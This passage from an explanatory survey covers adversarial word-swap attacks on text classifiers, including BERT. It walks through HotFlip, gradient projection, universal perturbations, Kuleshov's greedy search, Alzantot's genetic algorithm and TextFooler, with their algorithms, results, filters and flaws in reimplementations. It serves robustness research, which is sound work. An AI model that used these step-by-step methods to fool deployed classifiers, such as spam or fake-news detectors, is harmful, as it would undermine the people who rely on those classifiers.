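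They tried it on IMDB film reviews and two sets of Reuters newswires, and reported high-quality adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. In many cases, changing one word was enough. They measured quality with Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the words of one text must travel in vector space to become the words of the other. This measure can miss changes in meaning, because plain GloVe places words such as "east" and "west" very close together.

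Gong and colleagues withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying that it "lacks some crucial details" and that they would resubmit a full version. Other researchers used the method as a baseline anyway, for example in *TextBugger* (2018).

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested the attack independently, with much worse results. They attacked sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, and tuned each attack to bring the classifier's accuracy to a similar level so that they could compare text quality. The figures below are for the mildest setting against an LSTM that reads in both directions and gives some words more weight than others. Its accuracy before the attack was 96.8%. BLEU measures the overlap in words and phrases with the original text, and 100 means the two are identical.

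| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU | Sentence similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift by the gradient's sign, then project | 93.0% | 34.6 | 0.17 |
| Shift by the gradient, then project | 93.4% | 29.1 | 0.10 |
| DeepFool, then project | 94.7% | 20.1 | 0.62 |
| Project, then swap words one at a time | 91.7% | 64.7 | 0.39 |
| HotFlip, one word | 92.5% | 92.6 | 0.67 |

The first three attacks rewrote most of the text to gain two to four points. HotFlip gained slightly more by changing one word. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two gradient-step attacks tend to produce "word salad".

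Part of the problem is that projection applies to all the words at once, including those that hardly affect the label. The fourth attack, by Tsai and colleagues, starts from the same projected words but swaps them in one at a time, beginning with the most vulnerable positions, and stops early. This roughly doubled the overlap with the original.

Xu and colleagues' results for a convolutional network, a classifier that looks for short patterns of words, also show the effect of step length. A small shift along the gradient, followed by projection, lowered the network's accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.4%. The texts that fooled it kept most of their original words, with a BLEU score of 89.0. When Xu and colleagues made the shift strong enough to bring accuracy down to 82.6%, BLEU fell to 20.6 and little of the original wording remained.

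Projection can work without access to gradients. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) estimates the shift using only the model's scores. The attacker tries several words near the original and records how much each one changes the loss per unit of distance. The sum of the directions to those words, weighted by these changes, approximates the gradient. The attacker then moves along it and takes the nearest word. If one of the trial words changes the label, the attack stops.

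### Limiting the shift to real neighbours

Another repair changes the shift itself. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allow a word's vector to move only along the directions to its ten nearest neighbours. If dₖ is the direction to neighbour k, scaled to length 1, the shift is

r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights α determines how much of each direction to use. The neighbour with the largest weight is the suggested replacement.

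Sato and colleagues designed the restricted shifts mainly for training. The error rate on IMDB reviews was 6.08% with restricted shifts, 6.12% with unrestricted shifts and 7.05% with no shifts, although they had expected the restriction to make the results worse.

The restriction clearly changed the replacement words. For unrestricted shifts, Sato and colleagues looked up the word whose direction best matched each shift. This gave "UNFORTUNETELY" as a replacement for "practise" in one text and "Analyze" for the end-of-text marker in another. Their restricted method replaced "practise" with "play", which corrected a learner's mistake.

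The attack created an adversarial text by replacing only the word with the largest shift. In a negative film review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped the label to positive. This is a real adversarial example, since no reader would think better of the film after the change. But in a positive review, the strongest suggestion was to replace "better" with "worse", which changes the meaning. The ten neighbours include opposites because they come from the classifier's own vectors, which had not been counter-fitted.

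Another problem, which Barham and Feizi point out, is that the weights α can be negative. A negative weight moves the vector away from a neighbour, and moving away from "worse" does not correspond to any replacement. Their version projects each shift onto the direction of the single neighbour that fits it best. It also drops the smaller shifts, keeping only the largest quarter in their main setting.

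They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. The original reviews scored 117.93. Unrestricted shifts raised the score by 4.60, Sato and colleagues' method raised it by 5.93, and Barham and Feizi's method raised it by only 1.09. Test accuracy after training was almost the same for all three, between 93.54% and 93.58%.

Neither repair guarantees a successful attack. The classifier may mislabel the review when a word's vector moves slightly towards "worse" but label it correctly when the word is replaced with "worse" itself, or the reverse. So an attacker still has to put the real word into the text and run the classifier again.

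### Word swaps with a similarity limit

HotFlip avoids intermediate vectors, because its first-order estimate compares real words from the start. Ebrahimi and colleagues developed it mainly for changing single characters, but they also tried it on whole words. They realised that the estimate alone would happily replace "good" with "bad", so a swap had to meet these conditions:

- the cosine similarity of the two words is above 0.8
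- they have the same part of speech
- the original is not a stop word such as "the"
- the replacement is not another form of the same word

The attack targeted a convolutional network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped one or two words per sentence and found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to classifiers that read whole words.

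Some of the 41 are odd. A sentence mocking the film *Enigma* calls its title "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse", and the attack replaced "good" with "terrific". The stronger word arguably makes the insult worse, but it pushed the classifier towards "positive".

Attacks using the same estimate succeed far more often without tight limits. Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier for short film reviews by changing one word in each, and their description of HotFlip mentions no similarity limit. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 30.1%, a success rate of about 62%. Ebrahimi and colleagues used different classifiers and texts, but the gap between their 2% and this 62% is so large that the filters probably account for much of it.

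The filters are not perfect either. In the invented example, "refund" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "good" and falls below the limit of 0.8, while "dull" passes with 0.97. "Dull" is also an adjective, like "good", and has the largest estimate of the remaining words, so the attacker would replace "good" with a word that means nearly the opposite.

### One shift for every text

All of these attacks compute a new gradient for each text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, looked for a single vector that would fool a classifier when added to every token of every text. They started from zero, repeatedly moved the vector in the direction that raised the average loss on a set of training texts, and scaled it back whenever it exceeded a fixed length.

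The shift, limited to a maximum length of 0.2, cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 92.9% to 58.5%. A random shift of the same length left accuracy at 93.1%, so the harm depended on the shift's direction and not just its length. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%. A tenth of the training data was enough to find a shift about as harmful as one found with nine tenths.

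Gao and Oates chose shifts much shorter than a typical token vector. On the sentiment task, about 84% of tokens' five nearest neighbours by cosine stayed the same after the shift. A classifier can therefore fail badly even when tokens keep most of their neighbours.

Gao and Oates also turned the shift into word swaps to get real texts. They found each token's closest neighbour after the shift, then replaced one token per text, choosing the one furthest by cosine from its new neighbour. In one example, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and a classifier of grammaticality correctly changed its label from grammatical to ungrammatical. They give a few such examples but no success rate, so the large drops in accuracy apply only to the shifted vectors.

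Behjati and colleagues make universal attacks by inserting real words into texts instead of replacing existing ones. They start from random words, shift each word's vector along the gradient, project it to the nearest word by cosine, and repeat over many texts. An inserted word has no original meaning to preserve, so it does not matter if projection returns an unrelated word.

Putting "abandonware" at the start of every news article cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. Guessing among the four topics would give 25%. A bidirectional LSTM still scored 89.1% with one inserted word, but five words reduced its accuracy to 25%. Inserting a single word in the middle of the article only lowered the first LSTM's accuracy to 92%, which suggests that it relied heavily on the start of a text.

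## Two attacks of 2018 that search among synonyms

A gradient only predicts how a swap will change the classifier's score. An attacker with score access can submit the changed text and read the actual score, as long as there are few enough swaps to try. With 15 candidates per word, a twenty-word review has 300 possible single-word swaps. Counter-fitted vectors can supply the candidates.

Two teams built attacks this way in 2018. Kuleshov and colleagues described theirs in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*. Alzantot and colleagues learned of that paper while preparing their own and treated it as parallel work.

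Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, compared a gradient method, which predicts the effect of each substitution, with Kuleshov's search, which tests it. Both methods used the same neighbours and could change up to 20% of the words. Against a convolutional network for Yelp reviews, the gradient method succeeded 9.1% of the time and the search 45.0%. On spam emails, the figures were 3.4% and 24.9%. The search took about seven times as long. Lei and colleagues attribute the gradient method's lower success rate to its linear estimate, which fails when a substitute's vector is too far from the original word's, as even a synonym's can be.

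### Trying every neighbour of every word

Kuleshov's attack changes one word at a time. The attacker aims for a probability of at least 0.7 for the wrong label and repeats these steps:

1. Look up the 15 nearest neighbours of every word in the text.
2. Put each neighbour into the text in turn, and discard the result if it breaks a limit on meaning or grammar.
3. Submit the remaining texts and keep the one with the highest probability of the wrong label.
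4. Stop if that probability has reached 0.7 or half the words have changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

A 100-word text has 100 · 15 = 1,500 possible swaps, so one step takes up to 1,500 queries, and replacing ten words takes up to 15,000. The limits reduce these numbers a little, because the attacker can rule out swaps that break them without querying the classifier. By trying every permitted swap, the attacker finds the one that helps most at that step.

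The limit on meaning uses the average of all the word vectors in the text, which may move by less than 0.2 in Euclidean distance. If the attacker replaces k of the n words, the average v moves by

‖v′ − v‖ ≤ (k/n) · max ‖eᵢ′ − eᵢ‖

where eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the vectors of a word and its replacement. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. So if the word vectors have length 1, an attacker who changes less than 10% of the words can't break the limit, even by choosing replacements that point in the opposite direction. The paper's pseudocode doesn't check this limit at all, only the one on grammar.

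That second limit uses a language model, a program that estimates how probable a text is. Kuleshov and colleagues trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on the same texts as the classifier. They required

|log P(x′) − log P(x)| < 2

so the altered text could be at most e², or about 7.4, times more or less probable than the original. Because the limit applies to the whole text, a swap that makes one phrase more probable leaves room for an awkward swap elsewhere. They switched it off for spam, which is often too garbled for a language model to be useful.

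### Chosen swaps and random swaps

The attack could have worked simply because classifiers cope badly with synonyms. To check this, Kuleshov and colleagues ran a control that picked swaps at random instead of picking the most damaging one. They attacked four classifiers, including naive Bayes, which adds up a separate weight for each word and ignores word order. These are the accuracies on Yelp reviews:

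| Classifier | Original texts | Random swaps | Chosen swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.8% | 9.0% |
| LSTM | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| Convolutional network, reads words | 94.9% | 94.7% | 39.0% |
| Convolutional network, reads characters | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.0% |

Random swaps lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 0.8 points, while chosen swaps lowered it by 71.3, a success rate of about 75%. Both kinds came from the same neighbours, so the LSTM handles most synonyms well and is vulnerable to the few that mislead it. A developer who tested it with random synonyms would have missed this weakness almost completely. The random texts may even have contained more changes, since a random search would seldom reach the target probability and might continue until it had replaced half the words.

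Random swaps weren't always harmless. On a fake-news task they lowered naive Bayes from 91.0% to 84.0%.

The control also can't show that the chosen swaps keep the meaning. The search favours whatever moves the score most, and a false synonym that changes the sentiment can move it a lot. Even if such neighbours are rare, a search that tries every neighbour will tend to find them. In a complaint about a Thai restaurant, the attack on naive Bayes changed "second worst" to "second largest" and "chewy" meat to "succulent".

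Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, reported new results with 20 neighbours per word, a part-of-speech filter and a target probability of 0.9. The attack changed about 10% of the words on average. It cut the LSTM's accuracy on Yelp from 94.7% to 33.2%, close to the earlier result, but naive Bayes kept 44.5%, compared with 9.0% earlier. The part-of-speech filter may explain the difference, though several settings changed at once. The 2018 finding that linear classifiers such as naive Bayes are especially easy to fool therefore seems to depend on the attack's settings.

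The altered texts also fooled other classifiers less often in 2021. In 2018, Yelp reviews altered to fool the LSTM lowered the accuracy of the word-level convolutional network to 64% and that of the character-level one to 83%. In 2021, those networks still scored 85% and 91% on such reviews. An attacker who can't query the target and has to develop the altered texts on a substitute would be much less successful with the stricter 2021 version.

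### Human readers and three kinds of error

Kuleshov and colleagues took 100 texts from each task and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the original and altered versions, with five judgements per text. The workers also rated writing quality from 1 (probably written by a machine) to 5 (probably written by a person).

| Texts | Spam | Yelp | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, original | 87% | 93% | 64% |
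| Correct labels, altered | 93% | 87% | 58% |
| Writing quality, original | 2.64 | 2.37 | 2.72 |
| Writing quality, altered | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.47 |

With only 100 texts, a difference of six points in either direction could be chance. The news results are weak evidence about meaning, because even on the originals the workers weren't far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

The quality ratings are also weak evidence, because the originals scored so low. The examples in the paper are in lower case, with "oov" (out of vocabulary) in place of every word the classifier doesn't know. If the workers saw the texts in that form, the originals already looked machine-made, and swapping words could not lower their ratings much.

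In a more informative test in 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues showed workers 500 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two tasks and asked them to rate how similar they were, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (identical). For Yelp reviews, 57% of the pairs scored 4 or 5 and 19% scored 1 or 2. For news, the shares were 51% and 21%. Workers could often still tell that a review was negative, but about one pair in five looked to them like two different texts.

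The 2018 paper sorts the attack's mistakes into three kinds. Some break the grammar, as when "never before" became "never until". Some change the meaning, usually because a word has several senses, as with the earlier swap of "shooting" for "filming". Others make a statement false, as when "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16" and "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama".

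The false statements are hard to filter out because a sentence about Thursday is as fluent as one about Monday. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest using software that recognises names and dates, and add that such errors may not matter in fake news or fake reviews.

### Why synonyms carry different weights

In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues attributed the different weights that classifiers give synonyms such as "definitely" and "certainly" to chance in sampling. Even if "definitely" is equally common in good and bad reviews overall, it may appear more often in the good reviews of one training set. The classifier then learns that it is a positive word, and an attacker can make a bad review look better to the classifier by replacing "certainly" with "definitely".

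Any one accident of this kind is unlikely, but a vocabulary contains a great many words. Take V neutral words, each with a probability of at most p of appearing at any given position, and a training set of D words in total. The paper shows that the expected number of words that wrongly appear tied to one class is at least

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the smallest log ratio between the word's frequencies in the two classes that counts as a tie.

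For example, suppose the training set has a million words, and there are 10,000 neutral words that each make up one word in 100,000. If we count a neutral word as accidentally positive when it looks at least twice as common in positive texts, then γ = log 2 = 0.69 and σ = 0.32, which gives at least 140 such words. This bound is cautious because each class has only half of the million words, which makes the true variance four times as large. With that variance, the same calculation gives nearly 1,400.

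This explanation fits the random-swap control. Random synonyms have accidental weights in both directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while the search picks synonyms that all push the same way.

More training data would reduce these accidents but wouldn't remove every difference between synonyms. "Awfully" appears in both "awfully bad" and "awfully great deal", so its weight partly reflects how often people use each sense. Kuleshov and colleagues also mention that dogs actually do come up more often than cats in spam, though they don't know why.

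### When changing one word at a time falls short

Kuleshov's search is greedy, and Lei and colleagues found a condition that guarantees a greedy search does well. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function is submodular if adding a word to a set raises the score no more than adding the same word to any subset of that set. In that case, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of changes.

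They proved that two very simple classifiers meet the condition. One is a convolutional network whose windows of words do not overlap, with further restrictions on its weights and on the swaps. The other is a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. Kuleshov's LSTM has 512 units, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Even where the guarantee holds, 63% of the best score might not be enough to change the label.

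The condition fails when swaps are much more effective together than separately. Suppose that swaps A and B each raise the probability of the wrong label by 0.02 alone but by 0.50 together, while C and D each raise it by 0.05 alone and by 0.10 together. With two changes allowed, a greedy attacker takes C, then D, and gains 0.10. To find A and B, the attacker has to keep a version of the text with only one of them, even though C or D would give a larger gain at that step.

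### Breeding altered texts

Alzantot and colleagues keep 60 versions of the text at once. They change each version with a routine called Perturb:

1. Pick a word at random, but never a common article or preposition. A word with eight neighbours within the distance limit is eight times as likely to come up as a word with one.
2. Take the word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours and drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
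3. Rank the remaining neighbours with a language model trained on a billion words, and keep the four that best fit the surrounding text.
4. Try each of the four in the text and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

A genetic algorithm then combines the versions over up to 20 rounds, called generations. In each generation, the attacker checks whether the best version has the wrong label and stops if it does. Otherwise, the attacker carries that version into the next generation unchanged and creates 59 new ones.

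For each new version, the attacker draws two parents at random, favouring those with high scores. In a step called crossover, it takes the word at each position from either parent with equal probability. The positions match because swaps never change the length of the text. If one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other "terrible acting, horrific plot", the child has a one in four chance of getting "horrific" twice. Perturb then mutates the child by changing one more word.

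Each call to Perturb needs up to four queries, so the first 60 versions take up to 240 and each later generation up to 236. All 20 generations would take about 5,000 queries if the attacker reuses the scores from step 4, but most attacks finish much sooner. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran the genetic attack on another film-review classifier and counted 1,428 queries on average, slightly fewer than the maximum for a single step of Kuleshov's search on a 100-word text.

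### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One was an LSTM that labelled IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. The other took a pair of sentences from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a premise and a hypothesis, and decided with 83% accuracy whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the hypothesis and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse.

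| Attack | Task | Success rate | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic search | IMDB | 97% | 14.7% |
| Perturb applied greedily | IMDB | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic search | SNLI | 70% | 23% |

They shortened the reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of them, so 14.7% is about 15 words in a 100-word review. An SNLI hypothesis has only nine words on average, and its limit of 25% allows two changes, so a lower success rate on SNLI is unsurprising. The greedy version never succeeded on SNLI within the limit.

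The gap between 97% and 52% doesn't mean that genetic search beats greedy search in general, because the greedy version picks its words at random, whereas Kuleshov's search tests every position. The greedy version also uses only 80 queries for twenty replacements, at four queries each, while a typical genetic attack uses well over a thousand. In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues called the genetic algorithm a refinement of their own method, but left adding it to future work.

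In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" with "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". It also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The LSTM labelled the original negative with 78% confidence and the new version positive with 59.8% confidence. "Horrific" is at least as harsh as "terrible", so the review still reads as negative. Perhaps "horrific" appeared in favourable reviews of horror films in the LSTM's training data, although the paper doesn't test this.

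Some successes were easier. In another review, replacing "trite" with "petty" changed the LSTM's prediction, but the model had been only 50.53% confident that the original was negative. Both reviews count equally toward the success rate.

### What the volunteers judged

Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that the changes hardly affected human judgement. This is plausible, but they report no volunteer labels for the unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the other 7.7% of answers would have differed from the original label even without the changes.

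The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, though the paper calls the difference small. The two results are compatible, because a review can lose much of its original wording and still be clearly negative. Later raters judged the attack's output more harshly.

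### Training on a thousand altered reviews

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend against the attack by training on adversarial examples. They generated 1,000 from the IMDB training reviews, added them to the training set with their correct labels and trained a model from scratch. The new model labelled almost all of those 1,000 texts correctly, but a new attack on the test reviews worked as well as before.

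They take this as a sign of how varied the attack's texts are. The model had learned those particular texts, and the genetic search found others. But 1,000 texts are also few beside 25,000 ordinary training reviews. Lei and colleagues generated adversarial examples from 20% of their training data, and the after-attack accuracy of their Yelp LSTM rose from 30.0% to 46.7%. Their attack also paraphrased whole sentences, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the amount of added data may well matter.

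### What the filters let through

The two attacks make different choices at almost every point:

| | Kuleshov's greedy attack (2018) | Alzantot's genetic attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words to try | all of them, at every step | one at random |
| Candidates per word | 15 nearest | up to 8, within a distance of 0.5 |
| Language model | rejects texts whose log probability moves by 2 or more | keeps the 4 best candidates |
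| Limit on the whole text's meaning | averaged vector moves by less than 0.2 | none |
| Largest share of words changed | 50% | 20% or 25% |

The greedy attack takes a word's 15 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If a word has three good synonyms, the other twelve candidates are the next closest words. Kuleshov and colleagues note that "before" and "until" are far apart in their vectors, so a distance limit like Alzantot's might have prevented "never until". But it can't catch wrong senses such as "filming".

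Alzantot's language model only ranks the candidates, so if four or fewer neighbours are within the distance limit, all of them pass, even if none fits the sentence. Zhang and colleagues found substitutions that don't fit when they ran the attack on SNLI. "Empty trash cans are sitting on a beach" became "empties trash cans are sitting on a beach", and "a male" became "a masculine". Kuleshov's limit can reject every candidate for a word, which would stop some of these errors. But a trigram model scores only three words at a time, so it can easily fail to penalise a verb that no longer agrees with a distant subject.

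A language model's fluency score does not show whether a sentence has kept its meaning. Zhang and colleagues' attack chooses words by their fluency and their effect on the classifier, and does not require them to be synonyms. Its SNLI texts were much more fluent than the genetic attack's, with a perplexity of 359 against 834. But it changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The new sentence is good English but makes a different claim, so the classifier's new label may have been correct.

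Reimplementations can alter these filters without changing an attack's name. TextAttack's version of Kuleshov's attack replaces the trigram model with GPT-2, a much larger language model, and never changes stop words or modifies the same word twice. The original attack continues until the wrong label has a probability of at least 0.7, while TextAttack's version succeeds once the probability of the original label drops below 0.7. With two classes, it can therefore succeed when the original label has a probability of 0.69 and the classifier still gives the right answer.

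## TextFooler ranks the words and then replaces them

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, first uses one query per word to find out which words the classifier relies on. It then tries synonyms for those words in order of importance. Both stages need the classifier's output scores. Kuleshov's greedy search tests every word before each replacement, and Alzantot's search picks words at random, so both can use many queries on words that hardly affect the label.

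### Scoring each word by deleting it

Let P_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to label y for the text x, and let x₋ᵢ be the text without its i-th word. If the label stays y after the deletion, the word's importance is the drop in probability:

Iᵢ = P_y(x) − P_y(x₋ᵢ)

If the deletion changes the label from y to z, the importance also includes the rise in the probability of z:

Iᵢ = (P_y(x) − P_y(x₋ᵢ)) + (P_z(x₋ᵢ) − P_z(x))

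With two classes, the rise in the new label's probability equals the drop in the original label's, so the score doubles when a deletion flips the label. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label already causes a larger drop than one that doesn't. With three or more classes, a word whose deletion flips the label may rank above one whose deletion causes a larger drop.

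The attacker sorts the words by importance and removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version of the attack also includes "no", "not" and "never", so the attacker can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of these words.

The released code replaces each word with a marker for an unknown word rather than using the deletion described in the paper. A GitHub user pointed this out and was told that tests of both methods had shown no obvious difference. In TextAttack, the search module describes the unknown-word setting as the reimplementation of TextFooler's search, but the ready-made version of the attack uses deletion.

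### From fifty neighbours to one replacement

The attacker then works down the list, repeating these steps for each word:

1. Take up to 50 of the word's nearest counter-fitted neighbours, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Keep those with the same part of speech as the original word, according to an automatic tagger.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and keep it if the sentence similarity is above a threshold ε. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector, supplies the vectors for this comparison.
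4. Submit the texts that pass to the classifier.
5. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

TextFooler chooses only the last replacement for its similarity to the original. It chooses the earlier ones for how much they lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so only the filters limit how far those replacements change the meaning. The attack can change any number of words, and it fails only when it has no words left to try.

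Jin and colleagues show the sentence filter's effect by switching it off. One film review contained the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place". The attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off. In another review, "very expressive" became "very affective" with the filter and "very diction" without it. "Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter should have removed it, but evidently didn't.

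### A six-word review, step by step

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A dull plot with clumsy acting" negative with a probability of 0.95. All the scores in this example are invented. The attacker deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| plot | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.96 | −0.01 |
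| clumsy | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Deleting "dull" flips the label, so its importance is (0.95 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.05) = 1.10. After the attacker removes the stop words "a" and "with", the order is "dull", "clumsy", "acting", "plot".

To keep the example short, each word has only a few neighbours, and ε is 0.80. A dash means that an earlier filter removed the candidate.

| Word | Candidate | Word cosine | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "negative" |
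| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | boring | 0.86 | yes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| dull | bland | 0.78 | yes | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| dull | tedium | 0.74 | no | – | – |
| dull | blunt | 0.72 | yes | 0.74 | – |
| dull | slow | 0.61 | – | – | – |
| clumsy | awkward | 0.84 | yes | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| clumsy | clumsily | 0.79 | no | – | – |
| clumsy | inept | 0.76 | yes | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| clumsy | ungainly | 0.73 | yes | 0.83 | 0.38 |

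Only "boring" and "bland" pass all the filters for "dull". Neither flips the label, so the attacker keeps "bland", which lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.71. "Boring" is the closer synonym, but it barely affects the classifier.

The attacker then tries three candidates for "clumsy" in the new text. Both "awkward" and "ungainly" bring the probability below 0.5. "Ungainly" brings it lower, but the attacker chooses "awkward" because it leaves the text more similar to the original. The classifier labels the result, "A bland plot with awkward acting", positive with a probability of 0.54.

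The attack took one query for the original text, six for the deletions, two for "dull" and three for "clumsy", or 12 in total. In general, an attack on a text of n words takes

1 + n + k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

queries, where m is the number of words the attacker tries to replace and each k is the number of candidates that pass the filters for one of them.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test texts from each of several tasks. These included MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, and AG News, a set of short news items on four topics.

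| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack success rate was about 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. The fake-news classifier kept the most accuracy because the attack could easily make real articles look fake to it, but making fake articles look real was much harder.

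Older classifiers did worse than BERT under attack. On IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% and a convolutional network's from 89.2% to 0.0%. The attack changed only 5.1% of the words for the LSTM and 3.5% for the convolutional network.

Much of this success comes from the ranking. As a control, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words and chose replacements in the same way, but picked the words to replace at random. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% for ranked words, and to 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%.

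### Why long texts need a smaller share of changes

The attack changed 16.7% of the words in an MR review but only 6.1% in an IMDB review. At the average review lengths, that is about three words for MR and 13 for IMDB. The IMDB reviews were nearly eleven times as long but needed only about four times as many replacements.

A likely reason is that much of a long review describes the plot or names the cast and hardly affects the label. Those words add to the length, but the attacker doesn't need to replace them. A long review also has more influential words, so more of them will have a damaging synonym.

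Length isn't the only factor. Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB reviews, yet the attack changed about 21 words in each. AG News items needed the largest share of their words replaced, perhaps because many words in a sports report indicate that it is about sport. For fake news, 11.7% of 885 words is over 100 replacements, which is a lot for an attack that should leave the text almost the same.

### What the paper's human judges found

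Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 altered MR reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI, the inference task that Alzantot and colleagues had also attacked. Two native English speakers completed each task.

| Judgement | MR | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
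| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The MR texts came from the attack on the LSTM, so no judge assessed the film reviews that fooled BERT. The attack on BERT changed slightly more of the words, 16.7% against 14.9% for the LSTM, so its reviews could easily have scored a little lower.

The 85% agreement on SNLI matters more because small changes in meaning can change the correct answer. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" doesn't. Some of the disagreement may also come from judges who would have labelled the same sentence differently on another day.

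The similarity scores depend on the question the judges were asked. They could answer only "similar", "ambiguous" or "dissimilar", which counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. Morris and colleagues argue in their re-evaluation that people may call two sentences similar merely because few words differ. Their own raters judged the attack's output less favourably.

### The paper's thresholds and the code's

The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, but Morris and colleagues describe the attack as using 0.5. According to comments in TextAttack's version, an analysis of the released code and some empirical results point to 0.5, so the library uses that value.

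A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two vectors, and 0.5 allows up to 60 degrees. Lowering the threshold can only add candidates, up to the limit of 50. If a word has 60 neighbours above 0.7, the candidate set is the same at either threshold. If it has 12 above 0.7 and 40 above 0.5, the set grows from 12 to 40, and all 28 new candidates are further from the original word than the first 12.

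Counter-fitting limits the harm somewhat, because most listed antonyms should still fall below 0.5. Loosely related words have no such protection.

In the invented example, "slow" has a cosine of 0.61 with "dull", so it becomes a candidate if the cosine threshold is lowered to 0.5. Suppose that the sentence with "slow" has a similarity of 0.85 to the original and that the replacement lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.44. The attack then succeeds with "A slow plot with clumsy acting" after ten queries and one replacement, instead of 12 queries and two replacements. The lower threshold makes the attack look more efficient, but the replacement can change the meaning because a plot can be slow without being dull.

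The sentence filter contains a mistake that works in the other direction. According to TextAttack's comments, the threshold for the similarity score was 0.5, and the score should have been 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. A minimum of 0.5 would then have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees, which is almost no filter at all. The released code left out the division by π, so the condition became

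1 − θ ≥ 0.5

which allows at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. That corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.88. The mistake made the filter much stricter than intended.

TextAttack's version also compares each new text with the text as altered so far, not with the original. The pseudocode by Jin and colleagues does the same, although their description of the filter mentions the original. Each replacement can therefore pass the filter while the text drifts further from the original.

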